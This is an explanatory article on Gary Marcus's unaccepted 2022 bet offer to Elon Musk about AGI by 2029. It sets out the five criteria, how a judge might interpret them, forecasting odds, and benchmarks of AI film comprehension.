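# Gary Marcus's 2022 AGI bet offer to Elon Musk: the five criteria and how far AI has met them

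## What Marcus offered Musk in 2022, and what became of it

On 31 May 2022 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable and versatile as a person, would not exist in 2029. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, Marcus named five things he expected AI would still be unable to do that year: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in any kitchen, write a long program without bugs, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them, but he never replied.

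Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research dealt with how children learn grammar, and why they go through a phase of saying "breaked" and "goed". In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that neural networks alone could not explain the mind, and that a theory of it would also need symbols and rules. He has criticized the AI industry's optimism on similar grounds ever since. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Musk is the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and left it in 2018.

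Marcus was reacting to a tweet Musk sent to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey on 30 May 2022, which said that 2029 felt like a pivotal year. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes him as adding, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". Musk also hoped for people on Mars. He did not say what he meant by AGI.

People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess or predicting how a protein folds. VentureBeat (2022) defined AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the open letter that contained his offer, Marcus defined it as any intelligence that is both flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" that match or exceed a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits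 with coining the term in its current sense, told him he was happy with that definition. Because Marcus's definition requires reliability, a system that can do almost anything but gets it badly wrong one time in ten would have trouble meeting it, though it might meet VentureBeat's.

Nearly all the AI that people were excited about in 2022 came from deep learning. In deep learning, engineers build a large network of simple numerical units in many layers, show it many examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections until the network's outputs come out right. A language model is a network of this kind that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write prose, answer questions or produce computer code. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus reviewed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, its image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's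 Gato, a single network for many different tasks, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*.

### Marcus's case for doubt

Marcus's open letter is mostly argument, with the terms of the bet at the end. He began by pointing out that in 2015 Musk had said truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account Musk had said much the same every year since. Marcus gave an absolute guarantee that Tesla would not ship "level 5" cars, which need no human driver anywhere, in 2022 or 2023. He was right, and Fortune (2024) still described the technology as unfinished in April 2024. Musk's record is a good reason to give his dates little weight, but it doesn't show that AGI will come late. A forecaster with no skill can still name the right year, so Marcus also needed arguments about AI itself.

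The main one concerns rare situations, which engineers call edge cases or the long tail. Deep learning systems handle everyday situations well because there is so much data on them, and people who see this conclude that the problem is nearly solved. There is very little data on unusual situations. A person can still reason from incomplete information about what a strange object might be and how it got there, but a system that depends mostly on having seen similar examples has much less to go on. Marcus had been saying this since at least 2016, when he told an interviewer that driverless cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto and struggled with snow, rain or anything unfamiliar. His new example in 2022 was a Tesla that drove into a parked jet worth $3 million after its owner "summoned" it by remote control across a mostly empty airport. He claimed that nobody had a robust solution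 and that seven years might pass before anyone did, though he did not claim that the problem was insoluble.

Marcus also based his argument on the breadth of intelligence. He cited the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that the mind has parts that work in different ways, so that seeing a color has little in common with planning a vacation or understanding a sentence. He thought deep learning had become good at some kinds of perception but had made poor progress on common sense, reasoning, language and analogy. He had been showing audiences a pie chart of these abilities for about five years and had hardly needed to change it. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many. Researchers would therefore have to invent the missing tools, combine them, and turn the combination into products before the end of the decade. A household robot would be even harder to build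 than a self-driving car, because homes vary more than roads do.

His last argument was about engineering method. A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines and reason about what they do. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so its builders collect more data, add layers, retrain and test again, and fixing one problem often causes another elsewhere. Marcus pointed to the candid logbook of problems that Facebook's researchers published while training their language model OPT. He doubted that anyone could reach AGI through successive patches, and he saw no good proposal for another method.

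This argument depends largely on the assumption that each faculty of the mind would need its own technique. If a single method worked for many faculties, the list of things to invent before 2029 would be much shorter. For reasoning, at least, one method has gone further than Marcus expected. In November 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its language model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a major mathematical problem that had been open for a century and a half. Marcus's defenders can point out that Lean, a separate program that works by the kind of symbolic rules he wanted AI to use, checked the proof. But a language model produced it, and in 2022 Marcus counted reasoning among the things for which the field had nothing stable or trustworthy. His argument about rare situations holds up better, because it concerns reliability, and one success is little evidence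 of how often a system fails.

### The five criteria and the stake

Marcus thought the term AGI too vague to bet on, so he replaced it with predictions that someone could in principle check. He adapted them from a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, had just drawn up at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. They run from what most people find easy to what only experts can do. In 2029, he predicted, AI will not be able to:

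1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond what the text literally states;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines, either from a specification in ordinary language or by talking with a user who is not an expert, where gluing together existing libraries does not count;
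5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and convert them into a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification.

Two of these criteria drew on earlier proposals. Marcus had proposed the film test in *The New Yorker* in 2014, calling it the comprehension challenge. The kitchen test extends Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's suggestion that a robot should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

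Musk would win the $100,000 if he "or anyone else" met at least three of the five criteria in 2029, and Marcus would win if AI met two or fewer. Marcus required three because he thought success on only one or two could hardly show that anyone had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. In June 2024 he added that a single system would have to meet all three.

Under this rule, Musk could have won without a robot. Four of the five criteria involve only processing information, so AI could fail completely at cooking and Marcus could still lose. The rule is also generous to Musk because a system might meet three criteria and still fall well short of Marcus's own definition of AGI, which requires human flexibility and reliability across the board. But the criteria include some very demanding words, such as "arbitrary" and "bug-free", and how hard they are to meet depends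 heavily on how literally one reads those words.

### Backers, a host and no answer

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and author, matched Marcus's stake, and others joined within hours. The pool had reached $500,000 by 3 June, when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* in *Fortune*. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, tweeted that passing the tests would signify real progress, a more cautious claim than saying it would signify AGI. The conference World Summit AI offered to host a debate.

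Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing the bet on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on long-range predictions. VentureBeat reported that Kevin Kelly, the writer who co-founded the site, offered Marcus whatever help was needed. Kelly proposed hosting the bet alongside a related one already on the site, between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on whether a machine would pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029.

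Musk still had to accept the bet. In an update to the letter on 7 June, Marcus wrote that a week had passed without a word from Musk.

Wadhwa and Marcus thought Musk's silence was revealing. They argued that he should either take the bet, if he believed what he said, or admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. They had a point, since anyone who would be "surprised" not to see AGI by 2029 must think it much more likely than not, which makes a bet at even stakes attractive. Suppose Musk put the chance at 80% and agreed that an AGI would pass three of the five tests. His expected gain on the original offer would have been 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $100,000, or $60,000, and on the full pool $300,000. But such sums matter little to one of the richest people in the world, while losing in public to a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. Musk may also have thought the five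 criteria a poor measure of AGI, or may simply have been busy. His silence is therefore weak evidence about his beliefs and no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Later offers on different claims

In April 2024, Musk guessed in a conversation broadcast on X that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Fortune noted that he had earlier predicted 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not happen. Moments later, the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the sum, and Marcus published the resulting letter as *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no reply.

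The 2024 bet was about a different claim, one much easier to bet against, so the larger stake doesn't mean Marcus had become a hundred times more confident about the 2022 claim. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win, he and Hankejh would have needed to find only one piece of such work that the best people could do and AI could not, whereas the 2022 offer requires AI to fail at three things out of five. Marcus conceded that in Musk's place he would not have taken the 2024 bet either.

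He also listed things he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. Two of them closely resemble criteria from 2022: following the twists of a film it had not seen, and making coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen. Others, such as learning to ride a mountain bike along forest trails, involve little intellectual work, so they would not have helped him in a bet on the claim as he had interpreted it.

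By the end of 2025, Musk himself was talking about a later date. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), he thought his AI company, xAI, could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026. In May 2024, when someone at Google asked him how long AGI would take, he had answered "Next year."

On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote on X that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, and meant fields including coding, legal work, accounting and scientific modeling, according to a summary relayed by the Free Press Journal. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) said that he had again offered a million dollars and again heard nothing. He called the new prediction essentially the old one with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. That is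 a little unfair, because Musk had expressly excluded anything that involves "shaping atoms", which removed cooks, plumbers and mountain bikers from the claim. The narrower claim would still be enough to settle the 2022 offer, because films, novels, code and proofs are all digital. If Musk is right about 2027, AI will meet four of Marcus's five criteria with more than a year to spare.

Marcus and Musk have no bet on 2029. Marcus made an offer, other people promised to add to it, and Musk did not take it up. When Marcus last wrote about Musk's failure to respond, on 2 September 2026, he was referring to the two million-dollar offers, and there is no sign that Musk has since answered those or the original one. The only wager of this kind that Marcus has signed is with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and it has a different list of tasks and an earlier date. Marcus closed his 2022 letter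 by asking Musk to get in touch so they could agree on the ground rules. They never did, so nobody has appointed a judge for the five criteria, chosen the films or kitchens, or set a pass mark.

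## How the five criteria would have to be judged

Anyone judging who would have won has to settle several questions that Marcus and Musk never discussed. Some reasonable rules would require AI to do little more than a capable adult can, while others would be too strict for any human to pass.

Even the deadline is unclear, because "in 2029" could mean the first day of the year, the last day, or any time during it. Marcus wrote that Musk would win if anyone managed to beat three of the predictions "in 2029", and on the most natural reading a success on 31 December would still count. Questions on two forecasting sites use the same cut-off. The user who wrote *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* on Manifold, where people trade on answers with play money and the price works as a probability, thought the date ambiguous and chose the end of the year. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett also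 chose it for *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* on Metaculus, which combines people's probability estimates. A cut-off of 1 January would give Musk's side a year less, which is a long time in this field.

### Strict and lenient readings

The harder decisions are about how strictly to read a few adjectives and adverbs. Marcus asked for an AI that describes a film "accurately", answers questions about a novel "reliably", is "competent" in an "arbitrary" kitchen, "reliably" writes "bug-free" code, and converts "arbitrary" proofs. Read strictly, the criteria cover any film, kitchen or proof and allow no bugs at all, while a lenient reading requires only what a competent person does under ordinary conditions.

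| Criterion | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Film | A faultless account of any film | An account of a new mainstream film as good as an attentive adult's |
| Novel | Right answers to every fair question about any novel | Answers about an unfamiliar novel that are right as often as a careful reader's |
| Kitchen | Competent cooking in every kitchen, however odd or badly equipped | Ordinary dishes in unfamiliar home kitchens, with no more failures than a capable home cook has |
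| Code | More than 10,000 lines without a single bug, every time | A program of that size with no more bugs than a professional would leave after testing |
| Proofs | Conversion of every proof in the literature | Conversion of most correct proofs in ordinary papers, as a trained specialist could manage given time |

Much of the difference comes from the word "arbitrary". To a mathematician, an arbitrary kitchen is any kitchen an opponent chooses, so the robot would have to be able to cook in all of them. In everyday English, it is closer to a kitchen picked at random. Wadhwa and Marcus used the phrase "any old random kitchen" when they restated the terms in *Fortune* three days later, which suggests the everyday sense. A robot that can cook in 95% of kitchens will probably pass if the judges pick one at random, but will fail if Marcus is allowed to choose one of the other 5%.

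Some of the criteria may be impossible to meet if taken literally. When the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the offer in June 2022, one reader pointed out that a significant number of published proofs are wrong or lack key steps. To turn such a proof into one that passes a computer's check, an AI would first have to repair the mathematics. Another reader thought that a usable definition of "bug-free" would probably run to 10,000 lines itself.

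Marcus's own definition of AGI supports the lenient reading, because it requires reliability comparable to a person's, and people make mistakes. But unreliability was his main complaint about AI, so the judge has to consider it. An AI that describes one film well but invents a character when describing the next has not matched an attentive viewer. Even on the lenient reading, one impressive demonstration is not enough, because the judge needs to know how often the system fails and how often people fail at the same task.

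### How reliability compounds

Long tasks are hard to do reliably because small risks of error add up. If a system gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability *p*^*n*. A system that is right 95% of the time at each step will finish a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time.

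If each line of code counts as a step, a programmer who averages one mistake per 10,000 lines has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake. To succeed 95% of the time, the programmer would have to average no more than about one mistake per 195,000 lines.

Real errors are not independent, though, and a system that can check its work does much better than the formula implies. If testing catches nine out of ten mistakes, the risk of error at each of the 20 steps falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of an error-free result rises from 36% to about 90%. The formula therefore applies to the errors that remain after checking, and a judge who forbids an AI to test its code makes the criterion far harder to meet.

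The same arithmetic limits what a short test can prove. Barnett's Metaculus question on cooking requires at least twenty dishes and a failure rate of no more than 1%, according to the rules set out in Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. A robot that ruins one dish in ten would still have a 12% chance of cooking twenty without a failure. The judges would need to see about 300 successful dishes in a row to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

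### Help, cost and the choice of judge

Marcus did not limit the time, money or human assistance that an AI could use. The obvious rule is to allow it what a person doing the job would have. A programmer, for example, runs the program, fixes what breaks and asks the client what an unclear request means. Marcus's wording already allows for conversation with the user, and one Astral Codex Ten reader suspected that handling clarifying questions would be a better test of an AI's intelligence than the coding. The form of the request also matters, because an AI told only to "write me a program that does X" has to work out most of what the user wants, much of which a list of five hundred requirements would already specify.

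With films and novels, the judge also has to deal with contamination, meaning that the work, or discussion of it, was in the AI's training data. A Manifold user thought a chatbot could learn from study guides why Lady Macbeth washes her hands. The question's author replied that he would use a novel published after the model's training, give the model the whole text and ask questions about it. In *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, likewise took Marcus to mean a novel that nobody had yet discussed. Marcus did not state this condition in 2022, but without it the test could measure memory instead of understanding.

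Analogy with people is less help in deciding how much money and work to allow. If a company spent $50 million and a year of its engineers' time to get one program right, few people would call the result an ability that AI has. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), which sets out a later bet between Marcus and Brundage, suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, and leaves the verdict to a panel chosen by mutual agreement. The 2022 offer provides for neither. Marcus, who made the prediction, and Musk, who owns an AI company, would hardly be neutral judges. On Manifold, the person who wrote the questions judges them and states that Marcus does not. On Metaculus, the site's administrators decide the cooking question at their discretion.

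### The single-system condition

Marcus's original letter did not make clear whether one AI had to meet three criteria or whether three different AIs could each meet one. In June 2024 he clarified that it had to be "a single system", because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

There is a good case that he was only spelling out what he had meant all along. The bet was about artificial *general* intelligence, and requiring three successes makes little sense as a test of generality if they can come from unrelated machines. A chess program, a translation program and a program that predicts how proteins fold are not together a general intelligence, even if one company owns all three. The *Fortune* article also fits this interpretation. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that for anyone to say AGI had been achieved, "it would have to clear at least three" of the tests, and "it"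 most naturally means one AI.

On the other hand, people who bet are entitled to rely on the wording. Each of the five predictions begins "In 2029, AI will not be able to", and one specialized system could refute any one of them. Musk was to win if he "or anyone else" beat three, which doesn't rule out different laboratories beating different predictions. Marcus added the condition two years later, when language models had improved a great deal, and it can only make him less likely to lose. If Musk had accepted the bet in 2022, he would have had good grounds to object to it.

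Both arguments are partly right. The condition expresses the purpose of the bet better than the original wording did, but it also changes what would count as winning. Marcus broke no agreement, because none existed. But his offer was also a public prediction, so it is fair to check it in both its original and its narrower form. He has at least been consistent since. He predicted that in 2025 "no single system" would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* later marked this as correct.

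The condition also needs a definition of "system". If it means one trained network with no outside help, an AI that uses a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) might not qualify, although a mathematician who used one would still be one person. If it means anything sold under one name, a company could pass by putting three unrelated programs behind a single chat window. A sensible middle course is to require the same underlying model for every task but allow it the tools a person might use. Marcus and Brundage took a similar approach in 2024, when they ruled out "10 completely separate systems" but allowed some tailoring to each task.

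In practice, the condition matters most for the cooking criterion. One general-purpose model could attempt the other four, but a cooking robot may well run on a different model, built to control arms and hands. Its success would then not count toward the general-purpose model's total.

### Whether people could pass

One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether the criteria were "insane", arguing that very few people could meet all five and fewer than half could meet even three. If that is right, Musk could lose the bet even if an AI equaled a typical person, which would make the bet a strange test of human-level intelligence.

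Another reader replied that most intelligent adults could manage the film and the novel, and that a fair number could cook simple food. Only the code and the proofs called for specialists. Marcus's list deliberately runs from ordinary tasks to expert ones. On the lenient reading, an adult who follows films, reads novels and makes dinner meets three of the five criteria. On the strict reading, the objection is correct and even understated, because nobody writes 10,000 faultless lines of code every time or cooks well in every kitchen.

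Another reply was that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to what is fair to ask of a machine. Hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head, but it is reasonable to expect a computer to do it. Converting proofs might be similar, since much of the work is filling in tedious detail. Others on the blog doubted this, because an AI would also have to work out the intended argument behind a flawed or sketchy proof, which takes mathematical insight.

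The objection still partly holds, because one of the three criteria that an ordinary adult can meet is cooking, for which an AI needs a capable robot body. An AI that cannot cook has to meet the film and novel criteria and also the code or proof criterion, which takes a skill that few people have. Most people could not meet that standard, though a programmer who enjoys films and novels would meet it on the lenient reading.

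### What the forecasting sites ask

Barnett had put all five criteria on Metaculus by 14 June 2022, two weeks after Marcus's letter. Manifold's versions show how much an author may have to change a criterion to turn it into a question that someone can answer.

Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* doesn't require bug-free code, a standard its author considered silly and untestable. An AI passes if it writes a program of at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human's version. It may ask follow-up questions, run tests, submit more than once, and use existing libraries about as much as human programmers do. It needs to handle only typical projects, such as a website, and can pass even if it fails at highly secure code or an optimizing compiler.

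The same author's question on proofs, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, replaces "arbitrary" with a percentage. To pass, an AI must be able to convert at least 75% of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the mathematics sections of arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their papers. This is a demanding test on current research, and using new papers largely avoids contamination. But an AI could pass while failing on a quarter of these proofs.

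Metaculus's kitchen question is lenient in some ways and strict in others. The robot has to cook in only three kitchens that it did not see in training, and it may spend up to a week learning where things are and how to use them. The dishes must come from an ordinary cookbook, combine at least three ingredients and involve more than a microwave. The robot may take at most 130% of a professional cook's time. Anything that prevents it from making the intended dish counts as a failure, and most home cooks probably could not meet the 1% limit on failures.

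| Criterion | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% (October 2024) | no figure |
| Novel | 99% (January 2025) | 96% (April 2025) |
| Kitchen | 26% (2025) | 24% (September 2025) |
| Code | 95% (autumn 2025) | 80% (May 2026) |
| Proofs | 90% (January 2025) | 83% (May 2026) |
| At least three of the five | 96% (January 2025) | no figure |

The two figures for May 2026 may be somewhat older, because the Manifold page that showed them still listed questions about 2025 as open. Forecasters had generally grown more confident about the expert tasks. Manifold's forecast for proofs was 70% in September 2024. Metaculus's forecast for code rose from 88% in October 2024 to the 95% shown a year later beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023). The forecast for the kitchen task barely changed. It was 27% in October 2024, according to Barnett's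 *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, and Metaculus later showed 26% from 302 forecasters. Forecasters were also divided about proofs. On Metaculus's *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature*, 128 forecasters had a median of 85% but a mean of 75.5%, which implies that a minority thought success much less likely.

### From five sets of odds to one bet

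If AI meets the film and novel criteria, as nearly all these forecasters expect, it needs only one more. Ignoring the kitchen criterion, AI has a 20% chance of failing on code and a 17% chance of failing on proofs at Manifold's odds. If the two are independent, the chance that it fails on both is 0.20 × 0.17, or 3.4%, so the chance that it meets at least one is about 97%.

The code and proof criteria are probably not independent, since better reasoning would help with both and a general slowdown would hurt both. In the extreme case, where AI never meets the code criterion without also meeting the proof criterion, the chance of meeting at least one is 83%. The answer should therefore lie between 83% and 97%. The small risk of failure on the film or the novel, and the chance that a robot learns to cook, make little difference. With Metaculus's 99% for the film and Manifold's odds for the rest,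 the probability of at least three successes is 96% if all five are independent. Metaculus's forecasters gave the same figure when the site asked them directly.

In June 2022, Alexander concluded from Metaculus's forecasts that Musk would probably win, and that anyone else with $500,000 to spare could expect to make money by taking his place. This would be good advice only if the judge of the bet applied Metaculus's rules. Marcus never agreed to accept 75% of proofs, or code with as many bugs as a person's, and Musk's odds would be far lower on a strict reading. The forecasts also leave out the condition that a single system must meet the criteria. Manifold has separate questions, each about "any AI", and Metaculus's question is whether more than two of the achievements will "come to pass", so achievements by three different laboratories would count.

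Metaculus's users don't seem to equate meeting three of the five criteria with AGI. In July 2026 their median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, so they gave it a less than even chance of arriving before 2030. Robotics accounts for part of the gap, because the site's definition of general AI includes assembling a complicated model car from instructions, while Marcus's three-of-five rule doesn't require a robot.

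## Watching a film and saying what is going on

Marcus's film criterion grew out of his criticism of a chatbot. In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled a third of the judges in short typed conversations, and the organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. In *What Comes After the Turing Test?* (2014), written for *The New Yorker*, Marcus pointed out that the program avoided detection mainly by changing the subject, asking questions and making jokes. *Scientific American* later printed part of a conversation in which the program, asked how many legs a camel has, answered, "Something between 2 and 4."

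Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge" in which a program would watch any television show, such as *Breaking Bad*, or any online video and answer questions about it. Changing the subject would not help the program explain why a character did something.

Two years later, *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) addressed who should write the questions. Comprehension tests for people leave out what most readers would find obvious, but a machine might fail on those things. The paper proposed a game for three players: a reader and a judge, who have both seen the film, and a guesser, who has not. In each round, the reader or the guesser asks a question about the film and both answer it. The judge sees the answers without names and tries to tell which is the reader's. Everyone then sees the question and both answers, so the guesser gradually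 learns the story. The game ends when the judge can no longer tell the two players apart. By then, the players have a list of questions that covers nearly everything people would expect a viewer to know. The guesser's early answers also show how much someone can get right without seeing the film, which has since become a serious problem in testing AI.

For the 2022 offer, Marcus narrowed the challenge to films. (His later bet with Brundage has a stricter version, which adds jokes and spoilers.)

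### How a model takes in two hours of film

A two-hour film at the usual 24 frames per second has 172,800 frames, and current models process only some of them. Google's Gemini models have by default sampled one frame per second, or 7,200 for the whole film. *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes a warning in Google's documentation that this rate may lose the details of fast action. A car chase will appear in many of the sampled frames, but the sample may miss a quick glance between two characters or a hand slipping something into a pocket.

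The software then converts each picture into tokens, the units in which a model handles text, images and sound. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can hold at once. Fora Soft, a company that develops video software, gives Google's 2026 rates as about 300 tokens per second of video at high resolution and 100 at low resolution, including sound. At those rates, a two-hour film comes to about 2.16 million tokens at high resolution and 720,000 at low. A model with a window of a million tokens can therefore hold the whole film only at low resolution, which makes it harder to make out small details and fine print, such as a text message that may reveal the murderer in a thriller. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists limits for some models of about 45 minutes with sound and an hour without, so a user would have to cut the film into pieces and find a way to remind the model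 of what happened in the earlier ones.

Sound reaches the model either as a compressed recording or as text. Subtitles preserve the words but leave out most of the music and the tone of voice, so a sarcastic "I love you" looks the same as a sincere one. They also usually don't show who is speaking.

The model also has to find the moments relevant to a question. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) measured how much difficulty with this step lowers scores, using questions whose answers were in a known scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.4% when given the subtitles and frames from across the film, and 74.0% when given frames from the relevant scene only.

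In September 2026 Google introduced another method for some of its Gemini Flash models. According to tbreak (2026), a technology site, the model can now select which parts of a video to inspect, at what speed, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript. This should work well if the answer lies in one scene, but if it depends on a slow change over the whole film, the model may not select the right parts. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VideoOdyssey*, found signs of this when they compared GPT-5.2 alone with a search system that used GPT-5.2 to inspect frames. The search system did better on questions that require less than half a minute of continuous viewing (65% against 56%) and worse on those that require three to 15 minutes (48% against 56%). The comparison used only 150 questions, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

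### Benzon's protocol and the *Jaws* questions

In 2022 Bill Benzon, who trained as a literary critic, proposed a way to judge Marcus's film and novel criteria. A panel of three to five experts would choose a film made for the general public, write about 20 questions and work out the range of acceptable answers. They would try the questions on ordinary viewers first, so that the judge knew how well people do. The teams entering AI systems would not see the questions in advance, so that they could not tune their systems to them. Benzon also thought the judge should be ready to ask follow-up questions.

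Benzon tried the idea out on Steven Spielberg's *Jaws* (1975), in which a shark terrorizes the seaside resort of Amity. He thought an AI had to know that the mayor wants to keep the beaches open because the town lives off its summer visitors. The shark kills five people, but he would have accepted an answer that left out a fisherman who dies off screen. When asked how many sharks die, an AI should say two and explain that one of them is the wrong shark.

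Benzon's own answers contain several mistakes. He calls the shark expert Cooper instead of Hooper throughout, and describes Brody as Amity's sheriff rather than its police chief. One question assumes that Brody is a native of Amity, though he is an outsider from New York. Benzon's comment on that question describes Brody as an outsider, so Benzon had probably left out a "not". Benzon also thought that an AI would have to infer why a woman offers $3,000 to whoever kills the shark, because he didn't recall that her notice mentioned her dead son. The notice, which appears on screen, names the boy.

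Benzon had recently written about the film, and nobody would conclude from these slips that he hadn't followed it. But a judge who relied on the answer key might have marked an AI wrong for correctly objecting that Brody was not a native of Amity. Testing the questions on viewers first, as Benzon proposed, would probably have exposed the error.

*Jaws* would be a poor choice for the real test because of contamination, and one reader suggested using a film released in the past week. A good test would use several such films, include questions about scenes without dialogue, and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had watched each film once. The judges should also ask the AI the same questions without the film, and then with only the subtitles, to measure how much it gained from watching.

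### Tests on whole films

Researchers have run benchmarks with many of these features. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Early video benchmarks used short clips and often accepted answers of two or three words. Several from 2025 and 2026 use whole films, and some of those compare AI with people.

Zaranis and colleagues chose 53 old films, averaging 88 minutes, that had few user reviews on IMDb, hoping that models' training data contained little about them. Their annotators watched the films and wrote 868 pairs of statements about memorable events, with one true statement and one plausible but false statement in each pair. The people and models tested saw one statement at a time and scored only if they judged both statements in a pair correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. People who had watched the film and answered from memory scored 84.1%. Of the 22 models, Gemini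 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 63.8%, and GPT-4o scored 49.8%.

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about 61 sound films from 1963 or earlier that did well at the box office. The questions cover plot, characters, setting, symbolism and how each film tells its story. One question, about *His Girl Friday*, is where the camera is when a reporter goes in to talk to a condemned man. People, who could go back to check scenes, scored 82.0% on a sample of ten films. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.1% when given the full film and its soundtrack.

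Because these films were popular, contamination was a bigger danger. Bamman and colleagues asked three leading models the questions, giving them only each film's title and year, and each model got about 40% right. They then removed 151 questions to bring these scores down to about chance. Gemini 3 Flash did no better on films with more web search results, which suggests that memory had little to do with its score on the remaining 628 questions.

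In both tests, people were about 20 points ahead. He and colleagues found a larger gap on 100 online videos, including films and television, with an average length of 109 minutes. On questions about the pictures, people scored 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3%. On questions that required both picture and sound, the scores were 80.7% and 46.1%, and models were especially bad at recognizing sounds other than speech. But for the picture questions, Gemini received only 128 frames per video, or about one every 51 seconds. A person who saw so few frames would also have trouble following a film, so the gap may be due as much to the test method as to the model.

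*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, November 2026) uses the most recent films, 94 released in 2023 or later, again to limit contamination. Its 6,327 questions come closest to Marcus's wording, because they concern what characters know and believe and how far they trust one another, and the AI has to answer in its own words. One question is about how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine*, and the evidence for the answer spans 83 minutes. The benchmark compares each answer with a list of points it should make and gives it a score from 0 to 1 that combines completeness with correctness. Qwen3.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, averaged only 0.30 with frames and subtitles. Even with the full screenplay, the best model averaged 0.54.

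These very low scores are hard to interpret because Shaar and colleagues did not have people answer the questions. A person who gave a sensible one-sentence answer would also miss many of the listed points. A language model wrote the questions and the lists from the screenplays, and when two people checked 150 of the questions, they agreed on keeping only 83% of them.

### How much comes from the dialogue

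If a model could have got a high score by reading the dialogue, the score shows little about how well it can watch a film. All three groups that tested models on whole films checked for this by giving the same model different parts of the film.

| Test and model | No film | Subtitles only | Silent pictures only | Pictures and dialogue | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaranis and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4% | 58.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
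| Bamman and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6% | 48.1% | 39.3% | 61.1% | 82.0% |
| Shaar and colleagues: Qwen3.6 (score from 0 to 1) | no figure | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.304 | no figure |

In the two tests scored in percentages, dialogue accounted for most of the models' scores above random guessing, which gives 25% in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8 points above that, and could get 33.9 of those points, or 87%, from subtitles alone. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share is 64%. Some of its other points may come from music and tone of voice, since it had the soundtrack as well as the pictures.

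Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with only a film's title and year than with its pictures but no sound, even though Zaranis and colleagues had deliberately chosen obscure films. Choosing obscure films is therefore not enough to prevent contamination. Removing questions that models can already answer, as Bamman and colleagues did, works better.

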